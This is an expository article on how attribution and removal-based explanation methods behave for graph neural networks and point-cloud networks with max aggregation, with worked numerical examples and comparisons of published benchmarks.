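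### Whether one neighbour is enough of an explanation

The attribution (1, 0, 0) accurately describes the computation. The second message could take any value from 0 to 1.0 without changing the output. Someone debugging the network may want to know this, and the message's Shapley value of 0.433 could mislead them, since removing the message would have no effect.

The explanation (1, 0, 0) does not fully account for why the person falls ill. Suppose the network predicts an infection whenever the max exceeds 0.5. If the first sick contact stays away, the max drops only to 0.9 and the network still predicts an infection. If the second stays away instead, the max does not change. The max falls to 0.1 and the prediction changes only if both stay away. A doctor who relied on this explanation and isolated only the first contact would not prevent the infection.

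Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Here, either contact is sufficient for the infection, so neither is necessary. The attribution (1, 0, 0) gives no credit to one of the two sufficient causes. It also overstates how much the output depends on the winner, whose removal lowers the output by 0.1 rather than by 1. The same redundancy complicates tests that judge an explanation by removing the inputs it ranks highest.

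The second reading should carry more weight for the infection task, because Baldassarre and Azizpour set out to compare explanations with the rule of the simulation, and under that rule both sick neighbours count. They call explanations through max pooling potentially "incomplete", which is fairer than calling them wrong, because the neighbour that the methods identified was a source of infection.

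The two explanations describe two different trained networks, so the max network's explanation shouldn't necessarily have matched the sum network's. If the second sick contact recovered, the sum network's output would fall substantially, while the max network's might not change. Switching to sum to get fuller explanations would bring back the risk of wrong predictions for immune people with many sick contacts.

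### Repairing the backward pass

Another option is to keep max aggregation for the prediction and use a different rule to explain it. Baldassarre and Azizpour discuss an existing proposal from the LRP literature, which replaces the maximum during the backward pass with an Lp norm:

‖m‖ₚ = (m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + mₙᵖ)^(1/p).

For messages that are never negative, the p-norm ‖m‖ₚ equals the sum at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. Multiplying its derivative with respect to mᵢ by mᵢ gives ‖m‖ₚ · mᵢᵖ / Σⱼ mⱼᵖ, so each neighbour's share of the relevance is proportional to the p-th power of its message. At p = 2 the squares are 1.00, 0.81 and 0.01, and the shares are about (0.549, 0.445, 0.005), so both sick contacts now receive a substantial share and the harmless one receives almost nothing.

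Many harmless neighbours can together receive a large share of the relevance. The squares of a hundred messages of 0.1 add up to 1.00, as much as the square of the strongest message, and together these messages receive about 36 percent of the relevance. With 181 of them, the share rises to half. Max aggregation keeps such small contributions from adding up in the prediction, but they still add up in the explanation. Baldassarre and Azizpour warn that the norm can disperse relevance over unimportant inputs in this way.

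With a higher power, it takes more weak neighbours for this to happen. At p = 4, the hundred weak neighbours receive only 0.6 percent, and it would take more than 16,000 of them to reach half. But too high a power also shrinks the second sick contact's share, which falls to about 11 percent in the original example at p = 20. A suitable power therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood and the gap between the messages.

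Shapley values limit the weak neighbours' combined credit more firmly. Weak neighbours get credit only for the first 0.1 of the maximum, which they share with the strong ones, so their combined credit stays below 0.1 however many there are. With a hundred weak neighbours, it is about 0.098.

Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest treating the backward pass as a search. For each neighbour, the method would check what the network would predict if that neighbour's message were the maximum, and pass relevance to the neighbour only if the prediction stays similar. With the threshold of 0.5, the network still predicts infection when the maximum is 0.9 but not when it is 0.1, so the two sick contacts share the relevance and the weak neighbours receive none.

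| Rule for the max, with 100 extra neighbours at 0.1 instead of one | Message of 1.0 | Message of 0.9 | All weak messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Winner takes all | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to the messages (p = 1) | 8.4% | 7.6% | 84.0% |
| In proportion to their squares (p = 2) | 35.6% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| In proportion to their fourth powers (p = 4) | 60.0% | 39.4% | 0.6% |
| Shapley values | 50.1% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
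| Search, then in proportion to the messages | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% |

The search rule suits infections because it tests whether each contact would have been sufficient. However, Baldassarre and Azizpour report no experiment with it and don't specify how similar a prediction must be or how to divide the relevance among the neighbours that pass (the last row of the table assumes a proportional split). A strict cut-off also brings back abrupt changes, since a message just above the threshold receives a large share and one just below it receives none.

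The search is harder to define when messages have several channels. Suppose two channels carry information about sickness and the score is their sum minus 0.5. The sick contact sends (1, 1) and a harmless neighbour sends (0.1, 0.1). If the search replaces the maximum in one channel at a time, the harmless neighbour passes the test, because 0.1 + 1 − 0.5 is still positive. If it replaces both channels together, the score is −0.3 and the neighbour fails, as it should. But replacing whole messages could miss cases where two neighbours each supply part of the evidence, in different channels.

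Exact Shapley values can give nearly the same answer if we compute them for the decision instead of the size of the maximum. A group of neighbours then has the value 1 if the network would predict an infection from that group alone, and 0 otherwise. In the original example, whichever sick contact joins first changes the value from 0 to 1, and the harmless neighbour never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and adding a hundred more weak neighbours doesn't change the sick contacts' shares. But the airport formula no longer applies, and computing Shapley values for an arbitrary network means evaluating up to 2ⁿ groups of n neighbours. For large neighbourhoods, researchers usually have to estimate them from a sample.

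### From neighbours to walks

The infection network has one layer, so every influence travels along a single edge. In deeper networks, a neighbour's message already contains information from its own neighbours, and an explanation that scores nodes one by one doesn't show which route the information took. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which extends LRP by assigning relevance to whole routes, called walks. A walk is a sequence of connected nodes, one for each stage of the network from the input to the last layer. It can stay at the same node between layers if the network lets nodes send messages to themselves.

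In the example with sum aggregation, suppose the second neighbour's 0.9 is the sum of 0.6 and 0.3 from two nodes further away, and the network passes these values on unchanged. GNN-LRP starts at the target node and works backwards. It first assigns 0.9 to the last step, from the second neighbour to the target, and then divides it between the two earlier steps, so the two walks receive 0.6 and 0.3. Ordinary LRP would add up all the relevance arriving at a node, whereas GNN-LRP keeps a separate amount for each walk.

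For a graph convolutional network, a common type that adds up weighted vectors from the neighbours, the rule for one step back from node K to node J is

R_jKL… = Σₖ [ λ_JK hⱼ ŵⱼₖ / Σ_J′ Σⱼ′ λ_J′K hⱼ′ ŵⱼ′ₖ ] R_kL…,

where K and L are the next nodes on the walk, j and k number the coordinates of the vectors at J and K, h holds their values, and λ_JK is the weight of the edge. The adjusted weight ŵ = w + γ·max(0, w) favours positive weights by an amount γ that the user chooses. With γ = 0, the method reduces to a repeated version of gradient times input. The denominator is a total over all neighbours J′ of node K, so the fraction is J's share of a sum.

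Schnake and colleagues tried the method on a network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of randomly generated graph. The walks that passed through the node with the most neighbours, or stayed there, contributed most to the prediction. Walks among nodes with few neighbours were irrelevant or counted slightly against it. A score for each node could not have shown whether the node with the most neighbours mattered by itself or through its connections.

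This detail takes a lot of computation, because the basic procedure needs a separate forward and backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every node has ten neighbours and also sends a message to itself, 11⁴ = 14,641 walks of four steps end at each node.

Later algorithms avoid most of this work. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute the total relevance of all walks within a chosen part of the graph in one backward pass, in time that grows linearly with the number of layers. The method factors sums of products. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd equals (a + b)(c + d), which takes one multiplication instead of four.

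Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, search for the most relevant individual walks with an algorithm that keeps only the best continuation from each node at each layer. The search is exact for walks through single coordinates of the node vectors but approximate for walks from node to node, because many weak coordinate-level walks can add up to one strong node-level walk. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the single most relevant node-level walk exactly, in comparable time.

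Xiong and colleagues tested their approximate search on simulated epidemics in graphs of 1,000 people. Two percent were infected at the start, and carriers infected their neighbours with probability 0.6 over four time steps. A four-layer graph convolutional network predicted who would be infected with 82.5 percent accuracy, close to the 83.1 percent possible with full knowledge of the simulation. Among the five most relevant walks, the search recovered the true chain of infection with 94 percent recall. Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, while scoring every walk would have taken over 3,000 years.

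In one of these graphs, three chains could have carried the infection to the target person, and the three most relevant walks were exactly those chains. The node with two sick neighbours lacked such a complete explanation, but the network in this test used linear aggregation. The rules that Schnake and colleagues give for three common architectures also assume linear aggregation, so none of them covers max. They list GraphSAGE, which others use with several aggregators, only in its mean version.

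Xiong and colleagues note that their search works for any network with a propagation rule of the right form. One could write such a rule for max by giving the winner in each channel a share of 1 and every other neighbour a share of 0. The fast search would then run, but the losing neighbours' walks would have zero relevance. In the example, the two walks through the second neighbour would drop from 0.6 and 0.3 to zero. In a network with a single channel and max aggregation in every layer, only one walk to each target would keep any relevance, even if three chains of infection led to that target.

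## Removal tests when one neighbour can replace another

The attribution methods described so far mostly work backwards through the network from a single prediction. Other methods change the input and measure how the output responds. If the network stops predicting an infection after a contact is removed, that contact must have mattered. A contact may also have mattered even if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged, because another sick contact may have taken its place.

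### Removing one neighbour at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out removal, also known as occlusion. It gives neighbour i the score

Δᵢ = f(G) − f(G without i),

where f(G) is the network's output for the graph G. Take the messages 1.0 and 0.9 from two sick contacts and 0.1 from a harmless one again, with the same decision threshold of 0.5. Under sum, the scores are (1.0, 0.9, 0.1), the same as with LRP and Shapley values. Under max they are (0.1, 0, 0), because the second message takes over when the first disappears.

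The second contact's Shapley value was 0.433, but leave-one-out removal only measures a neighbour's effect when it joins last. If the two strongest messages were both 1.0, every leave-one-out score under max would be zero, and the method would not attribute the prediction to any neighbour.

As before, the max network's decision changes only if both sick contacts are removed. The same is true of the sum network, whose total is still 1.0 without the first contact but only 0.1 without both. Either contact alone is therefore enough to keep the decision in both networks, but only the sum network's individual scores show how much the pair matters. Its individual drops of 1.0 and 0.9 add up to the joint drop of 1.9. Under max, the individual drops add up to only 0.1, while the joint drop is 0.9.

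Testing larger groups would find the second contact, but the number of groups grows quickly. A node with 100 neighbours has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. For max with a single channel, we can avoid testing every group by repeatedly removing the neighbour with the largest message and recomputing the output until the decision changes. This removes exactly the neighbours whose messages exceed 0.5, which is the smallest group whose removal changes the decision. With several channels, the largest message may come from a different neighbour in each channel, and the best order of removal is no longer obvious.

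### Learned masks

GNNExplainer, one of the most widely used explanation methods for graph neural networks, looks for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. It looks for the subgraph S that shares the most information with the prediction Y:

maximise I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S).

H(Y), the uncertainty about the trained network's prediction, doesn't depend on the subgraph S, so the task is to find a subgraph that leaves as little uncertainty as possible. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues note in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) that an exact search is infeasible because the number of subgraphs grows exponentially. GNNExplainer instead uses gradient descent to learn a mask that gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1.

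For the three neighbours, a simplified version of the training loss is

L(w) = −log p(w) + λ(w₁ + w₂ + w₃),

where p(w) is the predicted probability of infection after multiplying each message by its weight, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the logistic function turns the aggregated value minus 0.5 into a probability.

Under sum aggregation, the derivatives of the aggregated value with respect to the weights are always (1.0, 0.9, 0.1). The loss has a single minimum at w = (1, 1, 0), so training keeps both sick contacts and drops the harmless one from any starting weights. With a penalty above about 0.34, training would also drop the second sick contact, since the first is enough for the prediction.

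Under max, the aggregated value is the largest of w₁, 0.9w₂ and 0.1w₃. When all the weights are 1, its derivatives with respect to them are (1, 0, 0). If the first weight falls to 0.85, the second neighbour's message, 0.9, becomes the largest, and the derivatives jump to (0, 0.9, 0). At each step, the data support only the weight of the neighbour with the largest message, while the size penalty pushes down all the weights. The mask can therefore settle at (1, 0, 0), with a loss of about 0.57, or at (0, 1, 0), with a loss of about 0.61.

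The outcome it reaches depends on the starting weights. If these are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second neighbour starts as the winner in about 45 percent of runs and stays the winner. Two runs on the same trained network could then attribute the same infection to different people. Each explanation would include one genuine source and omit the other.

### Sufficiency and necessity

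Removal can also score an explanation that came from another method. Let E be the part of the graph that the explanation selects, and let g be the probability that the network gives to its original prediction. Two common scores are

sufficiency gap = g(G) − g(E)

necessity gap = g(G) − g(G without E).

A good explanation should have a small sufficiency gap, because E alone preserves the prediction, and a large necessity gap, because the prediction fails without E. Longa and colleagues call the necessity gap comprehensiveness. They average each gap over 99 cut-offs between 0 and 1 because most methods return graded importance scores instead of a definite subgraph.

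The table below applies the same subtraction to the aggregated value instead of the probability.

| Neighbours in the explanation | Max: drop if only these stay | Max: drop if these go | Sum: drop if only these stay | Sum: drop if these go | Does the decision change if these go? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| First | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Second | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | No |
| First and second | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Yes |
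| Third | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | No |

Under max, the first neighbour alone is a perfectly sufficient explanation, but its necessity score is almost as low as that of the harmless third neighbour. A low necessity score under max may therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that another neighbour can replace the one removed. The sufficiency score separates the two cases, because the third neighbour alone can't produce the same prediction. But it can't be used to detect that an explanation has left out a second sick contact.

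For tasks that classify whole graphs, Longa and colleagues combine the scores into

F = 2(1 − sufficiency gap)(necessity gap) / [(1 − sufficiency gap) + necessity gap].

This is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. With the logistic probabilities from the mask example, an explanation containing only the first neighbour scores 0.05 under max and 0.31 under sum. The pair of sick contacts scores 0.36 under max and 0.59 under sum. This score would rate explanations of the sum network higher, partly because that network's output is larger to begin with. Proszewska and Siddharth warn that scores based on output values become unreliable across models for this reason, and their framework, AIM, checks only whether the predicted class changes.

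### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing nodes can create graphs that are very unlike the training data. The network's prediction may then change because the graph is unfamiliar, not because the network has lost evidence for its original prediction. Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency and find that only two accounted for this problem.

The objection probably applies more strongly to sum than to max. Removing most of a hub's neighbours can shrink a sum to a value that did not occur in training for that kind of node. Under max, each channel still holds a value from one of the remaining neighbours, although the combination across channels may be new.

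AIM makes the change less drastic. To test sufficiency, it keeps the explanation and adds each of the other nodes with probability 0.5. To test necessity, it leaves the explanation out and again keeps each other node with probability 0.5. If S is the resulting subgraph and c the original class, the scores are

sufficiency = P[ f(S) = c ], with all of E in S

necessity = P[ f(S) ≠ c ], with none of E in S.

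Random removal also reduces the problem of the backup neighbour. If the explanation is the first sick contact, the second is missing from half the subgraphs, and the decision changes in those. The expected necessity score is then 0.5 under both max and sum, compared with zero if all the other neighbours stay. The pair of sick contacts scores 1. But the harmless neighbour scores 0.25, because both sick contacts are missing from a quarter of the subgraphs. Random removal also helps less as the number of backup contacts grows, and with five, the decision changes in only one subgraph in 32.

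Another approach is to change features and leave the graph's structure alone. *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks* (Janczak, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, does this because every patient's graph contains the same proteins and connections, so a graph with a protein missing would be invalid. Some of its tests replace a protein's measurements with random values, and others use baseline values such as an average.

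In the infection simulation, changing a sick contact to a healthy one produces a graph that could have occurred, and the rule gives the correct answer for it. Using an average value would be less suitable because sick is coded as +1 and healthy as −1, so a value of 0 describes nobody in the simulation. Even a realistic change of features leaves the second sick contact in place, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar graphs but not the problem of redundancy.

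### Redundant evidence in benchmarks

If researchers know the true reason for a label, they can compare an explanation with it directly instead of running a removal test. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that redundancy is a problem here too, because when several explanations are correct, comparing an explanation with only one of them can make a good explanation look bad. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a related case, in which a network needs only part of a planted pattern to give the right answer. An explanation method that returns only that part may be describing the network correctly.

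Faber and colleagues list other pitfalls. A network might detect evidence of one class and predict the other by default, which leaves no pattern to find for the default class. A trivial explanation method, such as always naming the nearest neighbours, might score well. And a poorly trained network may not use the intended evidence, in which case it isn't the explanation method's fault if it doesn't find that evidence.

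To avoid these problems, they designed three benchmarks, one of which is another infection task. According to Longa and colleagues, it uses a random directed graph of 1,000 nodes, in which each possible edge exists with probability 0.004. Fifty random nodes are infected. The network must predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, using five classes: 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more steps. The true explanation is the path from that infected node.

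Faber and colleagues ran the infection experiment ten times with a four-layer network. By default, their code uses GraphConv, which adds up the neighbours' messages. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanation methods, reports accuracies of 0.81 to 1.00 for their networks. It also reports that they tested sensitivity analysis, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fits a simpler probabilistic model to the network's responses to random changes.

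Redundant paths are common in a graph like this. Each node has about four incoming edges, and a healthy node has an average of 0.2 incoming edges from infected nodes. Among nodes one step from an infection, about 10 percent should therefore have two or more infected neighbours. Among those two steps away, more than a third should have several shortest paths from infected nodes.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* tested a four-layer network with sum aggregation on a six-class version of the task and explained only nodes with a unique infection path. This restriction makes the scores unambiguous, but it removes the nodes where an explanation through max aggregation would be most likely to leave out a cause.

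Longa and colleagues kept the ambiguous nodes, compared each explanation with every valid path, and counted only the best match. They scored each match by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen correct node receives a higher importance score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Because only the best match counts, an explanation that includes only one of two infected neighbours can get a perfect score.

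The scoring rule affects which aggregator looks easier to explain. Suppose a node has two infected neighbours and 100 irrelevant ones. One explanation gives 1 to a single infected neighbour and 0 to the rest, while another gives 1 to both infected neighbours and 0 to the rest. If we score only the neighbours and take the best match to a single infected neighbour, the first explanation gets 1.00 and the second 0.995. If the correct answer includes both infected neighbours, the first gets 0.75 and the second 1.00. The best-match rule therefore hides most of the difference that Baldassarre and Azizpour saw between max and sum.

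Removal tests have a different problem with healthy nodes far from any infection. Longa and colleagues merged the classes into three and used two-layer networks, so their last class means that no infected node lies within two steps. They count all paths of up to two steps leading to such a node as its explanation, because the network has to check all of them. If uninfected neighbours send exact zeros, removing any one of them changes neither a sum nor a max, so leave-one-out removal gives every neighbour a score of zero, even though the prediction depends on all of them being uninfected.

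*GNNInterpreter* (2022) explains a class instead of a single prediction, so no one has to choose a correct explanation to compare its output with. It generates a graph that the network assigns to the class with high probability. But a class may have several distinguishing features, and one generated graph may show only one of them. The paper suggests generating several explanations per class, since each takes less than a minute.

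### Comparisons across architectures

Longa and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 12 explanation methods, eight architectures and six datasets. None of the architectures took the max over neighbours. GraphSAGE used the mean, while GraphConv and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) used the sum. The graph convolutional network (GCN) used a sum scaled by the number of neighbours, and the graph attention network used a weighted sum with learned weights that add up to 1.

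In graph classification, GCN was the easiest architecture to explain on average and GIN the hardest, but the best combination of architecture and explanation method used GraphConv. GIN and GraphConv both sum their neighbours' messages, so sum aggregation alone can't account for GIN's poor result. Longa and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may favour GCN because researchers developed and tested most of them on it.

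Mean aggregation hardly appears in these rankings because Longa and colleagues excluded any network with training accuracy below 95 percent. This removed GraphSAGE and the graph attention network from three of the four graph classification datasets.

The closest they came to a controlled test of aggregation was comparing GCN with Set2Set, which uses the same layers but a different readout, combining the node vectors with a small recurrent network. GCN was easier to explain overall, although Set2Set had the explanations closest to the known patterns on Stars, a dataset where the task is to count star-shaped patterns. They suggest that GCN's linear aggregation may be why it was easier to explain. They describe its readout as a sum when discussing this result, but list it as a mean in their training setup for every graph dataset except Stars. This inconsistency matters little for the comparison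 with Set2Set because sum and mean are both linear, but the result doesn't show how max would behave.

SubgraphX performed best of the explanation methods on average across the graph classification architectures. It searches for connected subgraphs and scores them with an adapted form of Shapley values, so it is less likely than leave-one-out removal to miss a neighbour that can replace another.

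In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared explanation methods for one architecture, which used sum aggregation over neighbours and a mean readout. They trained it on small synthetic graphs that imitate patterns in protein networks. In one benchmark, the signal was the average activity of five connected nodes among 12, which made it highly redundant. The network classified every test graph correctly.

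In that benchmark, integrated gradients and LRP each placed 72 percent of their attribution on the five true nodes, compared with 50 percent for GNNExplainer and 46 percent for sensitivity analysis. Spreading the attribution evenly over all 12 nodes would have given 42 percent. GNNExplainer always ranked a true node first, and Higgins and colleagues suggest that it finds a subset that preserves the prediction, rather than the whole pattern. This explains only part of the result, because a mask confined to two or three of the true nodes would have scored close to 100 percent on this measure. GNNExplainer must also have given substantial weight to nodes without signal.

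They also applied the methods to a network that classified breast cancer samples, and scored each protein by how strongly attribution was concentrated around it. With integrated gradients, the score tended to rise with the protein's number of neighbours (a rank correlation of 0.72), although the number of neighbours accounted for only about 20 percent of the score's variance. With LRP and sensitivity analysis, the two had almost no linear relationship. A network with max aggregation might behave differently, but they didn't train one.

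Proszewska and Siddharth's comparison included a network that uses a max, ProtGNN, but it takes the max over parts of the graph, not over a node's neighbours. The other networks were GIN with sum aggregation, a graph attention network, and graph kernel networks, which compare parts of the graph with learned patterns without passing messages. ProtGNN did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity, so a max somewhere in a network doesn't always lead to a low necessity score. But the networks differed in much more than how they aggregated. Also, where the true explanation was unknown, the researchers chose how many nodes to include in the explanation by maximising the sum of the sufficiency and necessity scores.

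Janczak's comparison deserves less weight. It set GIN with sum aggregation against GCN and GraphSAGE with mean aggregation on kidney cancer data, training each model ten times. When the test replaced supposedly unimportant features with noise, the prediction stayed the same in 88 percent of cases for GIN, 77 percent for GCN and 90 percent for GraphSAGE, so the sum model fell between the two mean models. The models also differed in their update functions, and their average accuracy ranged from 61 percent for GCN to 87 percent for GraphSAGE. Some GIN and GCN runs learned to give the same answer for every graph, which passes any test that requires the prediction to stay the same.

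None of these four comparisons varied only the aggregator over neighbours. Baldassarre and Azizpour did vary only the aggregator, but they illustrated the explanations without scoring them. One could test the effect directly by training the same network on the infection benchmark of Faber and colleagues, once with sum and once with max, and scoring nodes with one infected neighbour separately from nodes with several. If backup neighbours are the cause, max should have lower necessity scores than sum mainly for nodes with several infected neighbours.

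## Point clouds and the few inputs that fix a maximum

Removal tests show by trial which neighbours a prediction depends on. For max aggregation, a theorem identifies them directly, along with the new neighbours that could be added without changing the output. The theorem comes from research on point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners and depth cameras record from the surfaces of objects. The points have no order or edges, and their number depends on the resolution and sampling method and can reach millions (Xie and Tong, 2025, *Advances in Set Function Learning*).

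*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that classifies such clouds directly. The network applies the same small neural network h to each point's coordinates, which gives K numbers per point. It then takes the max over all points in each of the K channels and passes the K maxima to a final network γ, which scores the possible classes, such as chair or lamp. In graph neural network terms, h is the message function and the whole cloud is the neighbourhood of a single node.

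### The theorem and its proof

Write u(S) for the vector of K maxima that a cloud S produces, so that the network's output is f(S) = γ(u(S)). Theorem 2 of the PointNet paper states that every cloud S has a critical set C and an upper-bound set N such that

f(T) = f(S) whenever C ⊆ T ⊆ N, and C has at most K points.

To prove this, let C contain, for each channel, one point of S with the largest value in that channel. C has at most K points, and fewer if the same point is chosen for several channels. Let N contain every possible point whose value is no larger than u(S) in any channel. Suppose a cloud T contains C and lies within N. Its maximum in each channel is at least that of S, because T contains C, and at most that of S, because no point in N exceeds it. So u(T) = u(S), and γ receives the same input as before, however many points T has.

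Here is a cloud of six points with three channels:

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A wins the first channel and B the other two, so the critical set is {A, B}. A few changes to the cloud have these effects:

| Change | Sum | Max |
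|---|---:|---:|
| None | (2.6, 2.5, 2.4) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) |
| Delete C, D, E and F | (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) |
| Add 1,000 points with values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (502.6, 502.5, 502.4) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) |
| Add one point with values (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (2.7, 2.6, 3.2) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.8) |
| Delete B | (2.3, 1.7, 1.7) | (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) |

The added point changes the max because it exceeds the current maximum in the third channel, which puts it outside the upper-bound set. Deleting B lowers the max in the two channels where B was highest, but only to D's values, which are the second highest in both.

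The critical set is enough to reproduce the output, but justifying the output also requires the upper bound. Someone who knows only A and B can't tell whether another point has a value of 0.95 in the first channel.

Because so few points fix its output, a max network is also limited in what it can compute. Qi and colleagues prove that PointNet, with enough channels, can approximate any function that is continuous in the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either of two clouds to the nearest point in the other. Their construction divides space into small cells and uses one channel per cell to record whether the cell contains a point, but not how many. The survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) describes a result by Bueno and Hylton that PointNet can't approximate the centre of mass, even for clouds of a fixed size of three or more points. Suppose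 one cloud has two points very close to a and one at b, and another has one at a and two very close to b. Their maxima are nearly equal in every channel, but their centres of mass lie about a third and two thirds of the way from a to b.

### From points to neighbours

In one layer of a graph neural network, a node's neighbours take the place of the points, so the critical set has at most one neighbour per channel. The infection network had eight message channels, so an explanation of the aggregated vector needs to include at most eight contacts, however many the person has. It must also include the person, whose own features enter through the update function.

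The proof still works if messages also depend on the receiving node, because the receiver's vector is the same for all its neighbours. But each receiver has its own critical set and upper bound. A contact can supply the maximum in a channel for one person and in none for another, and a change in the receiver's features can change which contacts supply the maxima.

The proof fails if a message depends on the other neighbours. Some networks divide each message by the number of neighbours, so one new neighbour shrinks all the existing messages. The full version of PointNet has a similar complication, because two alignment networks each compute a matrix from the whole cloud, and PointNet applies each matrix to every point. But each alignment network uses a max over its own 1,024 channels, so the theorem still holds if C combines the critical sets of all three maxima and T satisfies all three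 upper bounds. The limit on the size of C then rises from K to 3K.

With several layers, each winning neighbour's message depends on that neighbour's own winners in the layer below. Tracing the winners back through L layers reaches at most (K + 1)ᴸ nodes, counting the receiving node at each step. With K = 8 channels, the limit is 9 nodes for one layer, 81 for two and 6,561 for four. It still doesn't depend on neighbourhood size, but in many graphs it exceeds the number of nodes within L hops.

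In a single layer, deleting a neighbour can only lower a max or leave it unchanged. This guarantee also fails with several layers. Suppose node v receives 0.6 from a and nothing from b, and that b would send 1 if it received no message from c in the layer below. The maximum at v comes from a, and tracing back from a never leads to c. Yet deleting c raises b's message to 1, which raises v's maximum from 0.6 to 1.

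### Missing points and extra points

Qi and colleagues tested PointNet on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, using 1,024 points from each object's surface. A version without alignment networks classified 87.1 percent of the test objects correctly with max pooling and 83.8 percent with average pooling. Deleting half the points at test time lowered the max version's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when the remaining points were spread out over the object, and by 3.8 when the deletions were random. VoxNet, an older network that converts the cloud into a grid of occupied and empty cells, dropped from 86.3 to 46.0 percent when half the points were missing.

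The bound of K points can't explain this result by itself. The network had 1,024 channels and each cloud had 1,024 points, so the theorem allowed every point to be critical. In practice, a few points supplied the maximum for many channels. Qi and colleagues' pictures show the critical points tracing a rough skeleton of each object. Nearby points on a surface also have similar values, so when a point that supplied a maximum is deleted, another point usually has a value almost as high.

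Extra points were harder to handle. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent when outliers scattered around the object made up a fifth of the cloud, but only for networks trained on data that included outliers.

Recent tests show the same contrast more sharply. In *Structure-First Point Cloud Learning with Mapper Region Graphs* (2026), networks trained on 1,024 points received fewer points at test time, again spread out over the object:

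| Accuracy (%) | 512 points | 256 points | 128 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PointNet | 87.4 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| PointNet++ | 85.9 | 61.9 | 23.1 |
| DGCNN | 84.3 | 60.8 | 24.2 |

PointNet++ and DGCNN also use max aggregation, but they first apply it to small neighbourhoods. As a cloud thins out, those neighbourhoods take in points that are farther away, so the messages change before the network takes any maximum. This probably explains much of the gap, because the theorem assumes that the surviving messages stay the same.

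On a separate benchmark in the same paper, outliers across the whole space reduced PointNet's score to 13.8 percent, while PointNet++ still scored 70.9 percent. PointNet also did worse when points were deleted, scoring 63.7 percent to PointNet++'s 78.2 percent, so its tolerance for missing points depends on the test.

Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten architectures on ten ModelNet40 categories. With ordinary training, their average accuracy was 90 percent on clean clouds and 87 and 89 percent under two kinds of density change. It fell to 30 percent when background points were added. Hiding part of the surface reduced it to 43 percent for occlusion and 36 percent for simulated laser scans. Thinning a surface deletes some of the points that set the maxima but leaves points with the next-highest values near most of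 them, whereas hiding a chair's legs removes both.

Training can make up for much of this. The accuracy of PointMLP, another network that uses local neighbourhoods, fell from 93.2 percent to 37.8 percent when *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026) cut its input to 128 points. A network trained on thinned and noisy clouds still reached 89.5 percent. That network also combined a max readout with an average readout, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and readout.

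### Choosing which points to delete

Random deletions mostly remove points that don't supply the maximum in any channel. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses full knowledge of the network's weights to choose which points to delete. For each channel where a point supplies the maximum, the attack multiplies the gap between that maximum and the second-highest value by the derivative of the correct class's score with respect to that channel. The point's importance is the sum of these products. In the six-point example, if all three derivatives are 1, A's importance is 0.2 and B's is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the attack deletes B first. It then recomputes the importance of each remaining point, because D now supplies a maximum.

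| Points deleted by the attack | PointNet's accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 89.2 |
| 40 | 78.9 |
| 100 | 69.3 |
| 200 | 67.6 |

Randomly deleting fewer than 200 points had little effect. Forty points are only 4 percent of the cloud, so robustness to random deletion is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker. But the attack's second hundred deletions lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, which suggests that many objects had enough substitute points to withstand it.

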